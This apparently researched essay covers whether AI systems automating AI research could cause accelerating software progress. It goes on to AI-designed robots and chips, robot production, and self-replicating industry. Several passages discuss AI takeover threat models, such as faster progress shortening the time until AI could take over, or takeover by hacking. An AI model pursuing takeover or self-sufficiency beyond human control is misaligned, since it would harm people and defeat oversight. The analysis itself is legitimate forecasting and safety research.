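METR estimates that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace while people still direct the research. If AI systems took over the rest of the work, progress would probably speed up again. The pace might jump to a new level and stay there, or each improvement might bring the next one sooner. Which of these happens depends on whether the supply of AI research labour grows faster than new ideas become harder to find.

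### More researchers and harder ideas

Eth and Davidson explain this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to halve the compute an AI researcher needs. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. The easiest ideas are now used up, so the next halving takes six papers, which the two researchers write in three months. The halving after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows because the workforce doubles each time while the amount of work triples.

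If each halving takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before, progress speeds up instead. The steps last 2 months, 1.5 months, just over 1.1 months and so on, and they total less than eight months however many there are. Ideas get harder to find in this case too, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

Economists usually describe the same contest with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

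dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is how productive each researcher is. The number *λ* measures how well researchers work in parallel. If *λ* is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. The number *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate halves each time software quality doubles. Thorstad's objection to the intelligence explosion is, in effect, that *β* is probably large.

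While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, *L* depends on how much compute the AI researchers have and how efficiently they use it. If *C* is the compute and *A* is the efficiency, then *L* = *C* × *A*. Ord puts this into Jones's equation:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If compute stays constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to *A* to the power *r*, where *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Dividing by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to *A* to the power *r* − 1. When *r* is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as the software improves. When *r* is 1, it stays constant, so growth is exponential. When *r* is above 1, it rises, so each doubling of *A* takes less time than the last.

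The table shows how much this matters in a hypothetical example where software starts out improving at a rate of threefold a year and compute never grows.

| Value of *r* | Years to a tenfold gain | Years to a hundredfold gain | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 16.4 | 55.7 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The three cases would be hard to tell apart in the first few months. But by the time of the hundredfold gain, software with an *r* of 1.5 is improving ten times as fast as at the start, while software with an *r* of 0.5 is improving at a tenth of its original rate. With an *r* of 1.5, the equation reaches infinity about three weeks after the thousandfold gain. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, but the equation might still describe a long stretch of progress before some limit takes over.

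Researchers use the letter *r* for both Ord's exponent and the ratio of *λ* to *β*. Chan and colleagues define *r* as this ratio. Eth and Davidson define it as the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, which equals the same ratio under steady growth. The ratio and Ord's exponent both exceed 1 when *λ* is greater than *β*, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates. But the ratio alone doesn't determine how fast it accelerates. If *λ* is 1 and *β* is 0.5, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.5. If *λ* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.25, the ratio is still 2 but the exponent is only 1.25, and the hundredfold gain in the table would take 2.5 years instead of 1.6.

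Progress can still be fast with a ratio below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case where software is doubling every month when AI takes over the research, and the ratio is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. They say this is roughly comparable to a year of progress in today's leading systems from software and hardware combined. If software instead started by doubling every three days, with a ratio of 0.9, the first year would bring about five years of progress at today's pace, but the second would bring only about a year and a half.

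### What the historical record suggests

Full automation would begin with a large jump in research labour. Chan and colleagues estimate its size from how much text AI systems can produce. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million AI researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow that the number could be ten times higher or lower.

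The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's systems. Eth and Davidson point out that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand people, though Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to change that within months or a few years. They roughly guess that automation might cut the time software takes to double in efficiency from about six months to one or two months.

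Whether progress then kept accelerating would depend on the ratio of *λ* to *β*. Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past software progress with the growth of research effort in three areas of AI. Their central estimates of the ratio range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values at which progress would fade.

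Averaging the central estimates gives a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months. By then, software quality would have doubled about 8.5 times, an improvement of more than 350-fold on the same chips. They assume that the ratio stays constant throughout and that nothing else slows progress.

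The average value of *λ*, 1.40, is strange because Jones's model normally keeps *λ* at or below 1. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers made progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they helped one another far more than they got in one another's way. The ratio could still be about right, since a record of steady growth gives a clearer estimate of the ratio than of either number in it. If the ratio stayed at 1.39 and *λ* were 1, the same calculation would give about 23 months, which is slower but still within two years.

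Eth and Davidson had earlier collected Epoch AI's estimates for several kinds of software. The central estimates were 1.4 for computer vision (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (an optimisation method), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Eth and Davidson consider the computer vision figure the most relevant. They adjust it for improvements made after the main training and for entirely new capabilities, either of which might double the ratio. Their resulting best guess is 1 to 4. These adjustments rest largely on judgement, and without them the estimates are much closer to the dividing line.

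All these estimates have the same weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area, which leaves out useful work in neighbouring fields and counts every author equally. The estimates also concern the compute needed to train a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on the compute needed to run it. Compute grew quickly throughout the period, so larger experiments may have produced some of the progress credited to researchers. In that case, the ratio would be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing.

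Accounting for other omissions would raise the estimated ratio. The model counts a more capable AI as a larger number of ordinary researchers, but one genius may do work that no number of mediocre researchers could. Ord similarly regards the equation as something of a lower bound. Because *A* stands for efficiency, the equation describes an explosion in the amount of labour but leaves out any increase in intelligence. The estimates are a reason to take acceleration seriously, but they are too uncertain to support a date for it.

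### How strong the loop is now

The historical estimates describe what might happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the partly automated loop could already sustain itself. In this loop, a better algorithm makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. For each step they use an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, the product of the three elasticities must exceed 1.

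They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On Epoch's data, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. The loop would then sustain itself if each point added at least about 15% to research effort, because 4.5 points would roughly double that effort, enough to double algorithmic efficiency again.

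Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point now raises productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research effort by only about half, so each round of the loop is weaker than the last.

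The fourfold figure is probably too high, for reasons Anthropic gave, and the survey covered Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8. The figure also measures individual people's output, but research effort includes compute as well as labour. These problems suggest that the true figure is below 9%.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Suppose AI raised productivity by only 20% over the first eight points, and the rest of the fourfold gain came in the last eight. The recent gain would then be about 16% a point, just over the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

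The threshold is also uncertain. It assumes a return to research of 1. Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.9 would lower it to between 8% and 13%, and 8% is already below the present estimate. This mixes two measures, though, because Ho and Whitfill counted only researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency across the whole development process improves tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. But research inputs may also be growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. If progress hasn't sped up to match, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

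So the comparison of 15% with 9% can't show that the loop is safely below the point of self-sustaining acceleration. It does suggest that the loop would need to be less than twice as strong as it is now to reach that point, rather than five to ten times as strong, as Naam claimed. Companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems, and by measuring how much each new model adds to their research.

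### Whether laboratories would run short of compute

A laboratory with millions of AI researchers would still have to test their ideas, and most tests need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI already used about 90% of its research compute on experiments in 2024, and the rest on the final training of models.

How much this limits progress depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, which is the question behind Erdil's comparison of research labour to an army's leadership. If research effort is the square root of the product of labour and compute, a hundred times as much labour with the same chips produces ten times as much effort. If every useful idea needs a large experiment, and human researchers already use all the chips, the extra labour may add almost nothing.

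Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to answer this question by looking at how AI companies' use of labour and compute changed with their relative prices. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't remove this obstacle, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

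Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow like that. Researchers may learn little from a small experiment about what works in a model thousands of times larger. But they can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI might become better at this than people. Companies could test whether experiments have to grow by varying their teams' staff and compute, as Besiroglu discussed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to make such a test cheaper, or at least asking research managers how much they would gain from twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

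Compute could also limit progress after researchers have found better algorithms, because some algorithms, such as the transformer, help much more in large models than in small ones. In an extreme case, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. If compute is 10, improving the algorithms from 5 to 10 raises capability from 50 to 100, but automated researchers who then improved them from 10 to 1,000 would add nothing until they had more chips.

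Researchers may have found so many algorithms of this kind because they expected compute to keep growing. If the supply of chips had been fixed, they would have had good reason to look for methods that work well in small models, as university laboratories do. Automated researchers could do the same, but the historical record is a poor guide to how much they would find.

Automation could still speed up progress a great deal without any runaway growth. One participant in an online discussion among AI researchers assumed that compute keeps growing at its present rate and that labour and experiments matter equally in software research. The participant also assumed that doubling compute quadruples AI labour, because a company can then train smarter systems as well as run more of them. Under these assumptions, research effort would grow one and a half times as fast as before.

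The software feedback loop then multiplies this gain. If each improvement leads to another two-thirds as large, the total effect is 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 and so on, which adds up to 3, and software progress would be 4.5 times as fast as today. If each improvement leads to another only half as large, the total is 2 and software progress would be three times as fast. AI as a whole would improve two to three times as fast, assuming software and compute contribute equally. If AI needed four more years of progress at the present pace to become capable of takeover, it would get there in 16 to 24 months.

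Others in the discussion argued that compute may well be growing more slowly by the time AI automates research, so the acceleration would start from a lower pace. They also argued that AI systems will have made many of the easier improvements before they can do all the work, so the final step to full automation would bring a smaller gain than a comparison with human researchers suggests. Another participant asked why AI that had only just reached a researcher's level would need fewer experiments for each discovery than people do. The participant thought good research judgement comes almost entirely from seeing the results of similar experiments, which take compute to produce. AI might compensate by learning from the records of every experiment in the company, which no person has time to read.

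### The time round the loop

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, so even the smallest gain starts to help at once. In practice, AI improves in rounds, and Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He shows that if every round takes at least some minimum time, *A* can't reach infinity by any given date, no matter how large the gains become, because only a limited number of rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

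Growth can run away in the strict sense only if the rounds shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Rounds of one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on never add up to more than two years. Rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. Ord proves that *A* reaches infinity in finite time exactly when the lengths of the rounds have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum. Very small gains can therefore be enough if the rounds shrink quickly, while even enormous gains aren't enough if the rounds shrink too slowly.

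This is a strong argument against infinite growth, but a much weaker one against dangerously fast growth. In the invented example with an *r* of 1.5, a hundredfold gain takes 1.6 years if improvement is continuous. It takes nine rounds, or 2.25 years, if the laboratory can use its gains only once every three months, and three years if it can use them only once a year. Even three years is less than the 4.2 years it would take at a steady threefold a year.

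Ord warns that automated research could be dangerous even if it made progress only ten times as fast. He thinks it quite plausible that growth would speed up while AI shortened the rounds, continue at a high but steady percentage rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and then level off. The ceiling might come from the chips, the training data or the current type of algorithm, and could be well below the limits of intelligence. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect the ceiling to be just above the level of the first AI systems that can automate research.

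The longest unavoidable step at present is probably the main training run, which can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers can repeatedly improve a finished model with further training, which takes less time. More efficient methods could shorten the main run, but a company that uses them to train an equally good model in half the time gives up the better model it could have trained in the full time.

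Another participant in the online discussion thought this delay could cancel out the whole benefit of automation. A language model can write far faster than a person, but it learns deep new skills only when developers train the next version. Automated laboratories might therefore be no faster than human ones at research that requires many such skills one after another, until someone invents AI that learns quickly from experience. A second participant replied that AI able to automate all of today's methods would probably have to be at least reasonably good at finding significant advances in general, so it might well invent this kind of AI itself.

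Evidence from a short period won't show which of these paths AI is on. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Its growth rate is clearly rising, but it would never reach infinity if that pattern continued. Signs of accelerating returns are some evidence that an explosion is possible, and signs of slowing returns are some evidence against it, but either trend can change later. Ord suggests that companies report how long their rounds take, especially for the main training and for later training on problems with checkable answers. Unlike benchmark scores alone, those times would show how much room for acceleration remained.

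### Whether other abilities would keep up

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow from broad capabilities, and only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. This feedback loop could therefore keep accelerating while progress in broad capabilities stayed steady or stopped.

Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds 10 points to some measure of broad ability, the second adds 5, the third 2.5 and so on. The measure will never rise by more than 20 points, even if the doublings come faster and faster. Cunningham and colleagues think something like this could happen if the data needed for broad abilities runs short. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so as models get larger, they may surpass people at improving algorithms before they do so at less well-defined work.

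Ord reaches a similar conclusion from the way researchers measure AI. Even with unlimited compute, today's methods might not produce good results in fields where answers can't be scored automatically. METR's time horizon could in principle rise to infinity, but this would mean only that a model never failed at the kinds of task in the test. The model might still be unable to learn continuously or think creatively.

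The narrow loop might bring only a spurt of growth. For example, training might have two stages that each use half the compute, with AI able to improve only one of them. Making that stage a hundred times as efficient would cut total compute to 50.5% of the original, so training would become less than twice as efficient overall. Some parts of the work also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast.

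Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment that provides some evidence of such limits. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which people also compete. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated labour cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents seem to have used up the easy ideas and had trouble finding harder ones. But their results come from a single run on a single problem, and better models may get further.

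AI can practise hacking on a computer much more easily than it can practise politics. A narrow acceleration could therefore bring a takeover by hacking much closer while doing little to hasten one that needed political skill or control of machines. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

Progress from automated research might not stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system optimizing only its benchmark scores could discover algorithms that learn from very little data and keep updating the model while it is in use. Such a discovery, which Cotra's sequence depends on, would remove much of the data shortage that had held back AI's broader abilities. AI might then acquire those abilities quickly, after a period in which its weakness outside research had made takeover look distant.

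## Robots, chips and factories

AI that could learn a new skill from very little data would probably be much better at controlling robots, but it would still need the robots. Language models can already design simple robots and chips, and a few of the robots have worked outside a simulator. But designing a machine is only part of producing it, and the world still makes very few robots that could take over varied physical work from people.

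### How AI designs a robot

Automated robot design is much older than language models. A program generates a body and a controller (the software that moves the body) and tests them together in a simulator. It keeps whatever performs best, alters it and tests it again. Eventually someone builds the result. In 1994, Karl Sims used competition to evolve simulated bodies and their behaviour, and Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack extended the approach to physical machines in *Automatic Design and Manufacture of Robotic Lifeforms* (2000). Early methods mostly adjusted structures that people had specified. A language model can start from a description in ordinary words and write both the body and the controller as code.

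*ArtifactArena* (Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models by having them design fighting robots. The robots fight in a simulator on a raised ring 15 metres across, and a robot wins by pushing its opponent off or pinning it down. Each model gets the rules and a list of materials, then designs the whole robot, from the shape of its body to when its controller changes tactics. Stronger motors weigh more, so a model can't simply choose very large ones.

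In one experiment, the models produced 5,250 designs without any feedback. About 43% passed a basic test by not losing to a heavy plastic block. The share ranged from 2% for two versions of Grok to 91% for Claude Fable 5. Some designs dealt with problems the models had never encountered in a match. For example, 96 controllers could detect that the robot was upside down and adjust its driving so it could keep fighting.

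Feedback made the robots better. When GPT-6 Astra could revise its design over ten rounds, using records of test matches, its best robot had a rating of 1539, compared with 1352 without feedback. On the usual chess Elo scale, that lead means winning about three-quarters of matches. Another model, Kimi K3, won only two of 15 qualifying rounds with its first five designs. Its sixth design still drove a low wedge under the opponent but had a body rebuilt around a central pivot, and it won all three rounds.

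Tiwary and colleagues also let the models write their own tests in an open workspace. Most models then produced weaker robots on the same budget, so they still seem to benefit from people organising the testing for them. The budget was only ten model calls, which may have been too few for the extra freedom to help.

The tournament ranks models against one another, so it doesn't show how they compare with human engineers. Nobody built the robots, and Tiwary and colleagues warn that a robot that works in the simulator may not work in reality.

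### From the simulator to a real robot

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Language and Physics*, built three soft robots that GPT-5 had designed. The robots have flexible bodies that bend when motors pull on tendons. When the researchers simply asked GPT-5 for a complete design, almost none of the results were usable. They then split the work among several AI agents, which proposed ideas, wrote the code and criticised the results. The agents also received an automatic report of what had gone wrong in each simulation. With this help, 96% of the designs were valid.

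About 27% of the designs could do their task after standard training, but the rate varied widely by task. It was 79% for pressing a button, 7% for opening drawers, and zero for brushing a wall with controlled force.

Each design took about nine minutes and cost 73 cents in AI use. Even counting the failures, a design that worked in the simulator cost less than three dollars, not including training. The researchers then 3D-printed and assembled three of the best designs, and all three could catch or grasp real objects. But because the researchers chose from among the best designs, and the tasks allowed a large base with plenty of room for motors, these successes don't show how often such designs would work in reality.

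Many designs that worked well in the simulator were impossible to build. A simulated tendon can pass straight through the robot's body, while a real cable has to go round it. A simulated motor can also be far more powerful than any real motor of its size, and it never overheats.

Searching for the best design makes simulator errors more harmful. Suppose that out of 1,000 designs, 50 succeed in simulation only because of a flaw in the simulator, another 50 succeed and would also work in reality, and the rest fail. Half of the designs that succeed in simulation would then fail in reality, even though only 5% of all the designs relied on the flaw. Better simulators would help, but engineers often discover a flaw only when they build a design.

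Controllers lose performance in a similar way. Developers often vary conditions such as friction and weight during simulated training, hoping that a controller that can handle them all will also handle the real world. This has produced agile walking robots, but *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) calls the resulting controllers "often conservative and brittle" in conditions outside their training. For example, a robot trained on surfaces from ice to carpet may walk cautiously on all of them and still fall on an unfamiliar one.

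Real robots therefore need training on real tasks, and AI can do some of the preparation. Training requires a reward function, a program that scores each attempt. In *ENPIRE* (2026), people recorded a few minutes of successful and failed attempts to fasten a zip tie, and specified how accurate and fast the scoring had to be. A coding agent then wrote a program that used camera images to judge whether the tie was fastened. To score attempts at inserting a pin, an agent combined images with measurements of depth and contact force.

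*Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, reports that people also helped set up ways to reset the robot, check its work and keep it safe. It warns that a reward function can confirm the final result without showing whether the robot followed its instructions. For example, the function could confirm that a cup is on the right shelf even if the robot threw it there.

Other agents run much of the research process. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes a coding agent that worked on the controller of a four-legged robot in simulation. It ran training experiments on four chips and had to deal with practical problems such as simulator startup faults. In *SEAR* (2026), agents collect examples of a robot at work, use them to train a robot-control model, test it and decide what to try next. This is ordinary AI research applied to robots, so progress in automating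 either AI or robotics research should help automate the other.

*SEAR* covers 330 simulated tasks but only five physical ones, and physical tests are likely to remain slow. If each attempt takes a minute, one robot needs about a week to make 10,000 attempts. A hundred robots could make that many in under two hours, so AI could learn physical skills much faster once it had many robots to practise with.

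### Designing and making chips

Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor* that their AI agent took 12 hours to turn a 219-word description into a complete processor layout, ready to send to a factory. They compare the processor's performance to that of an Intel Celeron from 2011. The layout is 70 micrometres across, roughly the width of a human hair, and leading AI chips are far more complicated. A manufactured chip could also have faults that the agent's tests missed. *CHIA* (2026) cites a later report whose title claims that a newer version of the agent built an inference accelerator, a chip for running AI models, in 80 hours.

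*The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026) describes general-purpose coding agents designing analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals. An agent writes a program that draws the circuit, tests the result and revises the program, sometimes hundreds of times. People provide the specification and check the work at agreed stages. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems have already found improvements to the circuits of production chips.

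The history of chips suggests that this extra research labour could be very productive. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a 2023 interview with Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman cited a period in which computing per dollar improved a millionfold while the industry's research workforce and investment grew 18-fold. Computing per dollar therefore doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled just over four times. If AI had done the research, each doubling of computing per dollar would have let the same money run twice as many AI researchers, far more than needed to offset ideas getting harder to find. Shulman thought the returns had probably since fallen, as chips approached physical limits.

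But he expected chip design to matter less than software at first, because a better design improves only the chips made after it. If factories added half as many chips in a year as the world already had, a design that doubled each new chip's performance would leave the world with a third more compute at the end of that year than the old design would have. An algorithm that doubled efficiency could double the output of every existing chip almost at once.

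### How many robots the world can make

A better robot design also takes time to have an effect. If a company needs 18 months to design a robot, six months to test it in real use and nine months to build a factory, production starts after 33 months. If AI cuts the design time to one month, production still starts only after 16 months, because testing and building the factory take 15.

The table shows Denain and Rivière's (2026) estimates of recent output, from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI.

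| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Humanoid output has grown fastest, but from a very low starting point. Denain and Rivière consider the trend unreliable because most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work, and people buy them mainly for research or marketing.

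If robots suddenly became useful, manufacturers would first need more factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that building one would take at least six to nine months in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. Manufacturers would also need more reducers, the gears that let a fast motor move a heavy limb slowly. The current supply of some types would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if none were used for anything else. The supply can grow, though, because reducers are much easier to make than chips.

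Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if demand for humanoid robots surged at the end of 2027. They think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million. They assume people manage the expansion without help from superintelligent AI or robots that build robots.

These figures don't show how reliable the robots would be. In his debate with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee argues that a million-dollar prototype that needs repairs after a few days falls far short of a human body that can work for decades. Keeping a million robots in use requires 200,000 replacements a year if each lasts five years, but two million if each lasts six months. Robot production could therefore grow quickly without adding many working robots. Manufacturers could greatly improve forecasts by publishing how long their robots work between failures and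 what repairs cost.

### Robots that build robots

In the third of Ord's loops, robots build factories that make more robots. The speed of growth depends on the doubling time, which is how long a set of robots, factories, computers and power stations takes to produce another set like itself. A system that doubles every year can grow a thousandfold in ten years, while one that doubles every two months can do so in 20 months.

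Shulman expected this process to rely on human labor at first. There would be plenty of AI but few robots, so AI could watch through a phone's camera and tell an untrained person exactly what to do. Office workers whose jobs AI had taken over could move into physical work. Meanwhile, companies would convert car factories to make robots, much as American industry converted to military production in the Second World War.

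He told Patel that the car industry could make a billion human-sized robots a year. He based this on the industry's current output of more than 60 million cars a year. If the average car weighs 1.5 tonnes, the same mass of machinery would make a billion robots weighing 90 kilograms each.

An estimate based on factory space gives a much lower number. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory can make about as many robots per square foot as a car factory makes cars. Converting every car factory would then yield about 55 million robots a year, still more than 3,000 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. Building that many would take over 100 times the present supply of some reducers. The estimate relies mainly on one factory's plans, and AI might design robots that are easier to assemble.

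A robot could pay for itself quickly. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives the example of a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker costing $30 an hour. Working around the clock, it earns back its price in six weeks. But this doesn't mean the number of robots could double every six weeks, because someone would also have to build the factories, power stations and mines.

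Shulman tried to allow for this. A factory that lasts ten years can normally spread its cost over those ten years, but a system that doubles every year has to recover most of the cost in the first year, which makes the capital for each robot about ten times as expensive. He expected savings from mass production, better technology and AI management to cancel out the increase, leading to a doubling time of less than a year, and later of months. But if those savings came to a factor of three instead of ten, the same reasoning would give a doubling time of about three years.

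Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, instead used government data on what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017 and what equipment and buildings it owned. He calculated the fastest the whole system could expand if machines did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction delays.

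A simple hypothetical economy shows why this is so much faster than growth today. Suppose 100 machines produce enough each year to build 80 more, and ten machines wear out. If people consume four-fifths of the output, the rest builds only 16 new machines, so the stock grows by 6% a year and takes 12 years to double. If all the output goes into new machines, the stock grows by 70% a year and doubles in about 16 months. Today's economy can't do this because it would run out of workers to operate the machines, but robots remove that limit.

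Binder's calculation assumes that full automation has already happened, and he expects growth to start more slowly. In his model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production reaches tens of millions within a few years. He also assumes no new technology, so a faster AI research loop could shorten these times.

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. This is close to Binder's forecast, though it sounds far more sceptical. If humanoid output started at 16,000 a year and doubled annually, the total ever made would reach 100 million after about 12 years and a billion after about 15. Shulman's forecast is faster largely because converting car factories would skip many of the early doublings.

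More extreme forecasts rely on new kinds of machines. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill discuss an industrial explosion in three phases: AI directs human labour, then autonomous machines reproduce themselves, and finally factories build things atom by atom. They consider a case for physical industry eventually doubling every week. Such speeds are possible in principle, since some cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, can double in a day under ideal conditions. But nobody has built a general-purpose factory that works like a bacterium, and Shulman preferred not to rest his argument on one.

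Davidson and MacAskill also discuss why self-improvement might have a stronger basis in physical industry than in software. Binder's work suggests one reason, which is that copying a factory needs no new ideas. The physical loop would therefore be less likely than the software loop to fade as ideas get harder to find.

### What AI would have to maintain without people

Self-sufficient AI would need power, buildings and chips as well as a growing supply of robots. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes robots that keep power stations running and repair the buildings that house the chips. To replace old chips or add new ones, the robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch circuits with lithography machines. The AI systems could delay some of this work by making their software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same hardware, but eventually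 they would run out of improvements.

They would also have to handle problems nobody had prepared them for. Materials would run short, their own industry might heat or pollute its surroundings, and a geomagnetic storm could damage the power grid. Cotra thinks long-term growth would require science well beyond what people know today. Even so, she wrote in early 2026 that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

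Part of the disagreement is about what limits today's robots. Cotra thinks poor control is probably a bigger problem than poor bodies. If so, better AI could make existing robots more useful almost at once. Binder points out that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so fairly simple machines can do skilled work when something intelligent controls them.

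Lee thinks robots' bodies are inadequate, especially their hands. Human hands have many touch sensors, which help people apply the right amount of force when picking up a delicate object. In the debate, Clara Collier describes roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack the sensors even to collect the training data for such skills. Other kinds of sensor might make up for the missing ones, as lidar does in self-driving cars. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned other machines to suit them.

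Engineers could test whether a robot's failures come from its control or its hardware by having skilled people operate the same robot remotely. If a person succeeds at a task where AI fails, the problem is probably control. If both fail, the robot needs a better body or better sensors.

Much of the knowledge behind chip production is also missing from books. Lee thinks that if every semiconductor worker disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the world's chip factories. His reason is that thousands of specialists know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without those settings.

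Cotra replies to Lee that companies could train AI on these jobs before any such emergency, because demand for AI chips gives them a strong reason to expand production. Cotra also says AI might become good enough at learning that it could pick up a job by reading the manuals, doing the work badly at first and improving by trial and error. Automated research matters most for this second possibility, because one discovery about efficient learning could help with thousands of physical jobs, including many too obscure for anyone to train AI on separately.

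Trial and error in a factory would still take time. If testing a change to a chip-making process takes a month, 20 changes that each depend on the last take 20 months, however quickly AI thinks of them. More factories would allow more tests at once, but they wouldn't shorten this sequence. Experiments could also damage production machines that take months to replace. AI might need fewer tests than people do, but nobody knows how many fewer.

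### What could slow the expansion

Binder argues that shortages of raw materials wouldn't stop an industrial explosion. Mining makes up only about 1% of output in his model, so even a large rise in its cost would have little effect. Cheap oil would run out first, but an economy without fossil fuels could still double roughly every two years at today's costs for solar panels, batteries and nuclear power.

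Regulation could cause longer delays, especially where factories and power stations need permits. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth* covers Binder's argument that output could still double about once a year under heavy regulation, and that competition would make restrictions hard to sustain because a country that banned the robots would fall behind one that allowed them. This is a good reason to doubt that one country's ban would delay the technology for long, but it wouldn't apply if all the countries able to build advanced robots and chips enforced the same limits. Cotra expects little delay inside the AI industry because it is lightly regulated and could buy or build parts of the supply chain that were slow to automate.

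Lee's reporting on robots makes him doubt that companies will expand so quickly. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements. The robots worked well and seemed ready to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. He suspects that repairs, human help and low profits held them back. Much more capable AI would reduce some of these costs, so the example is weaker evidence of what will happen once AI can do most physical work.

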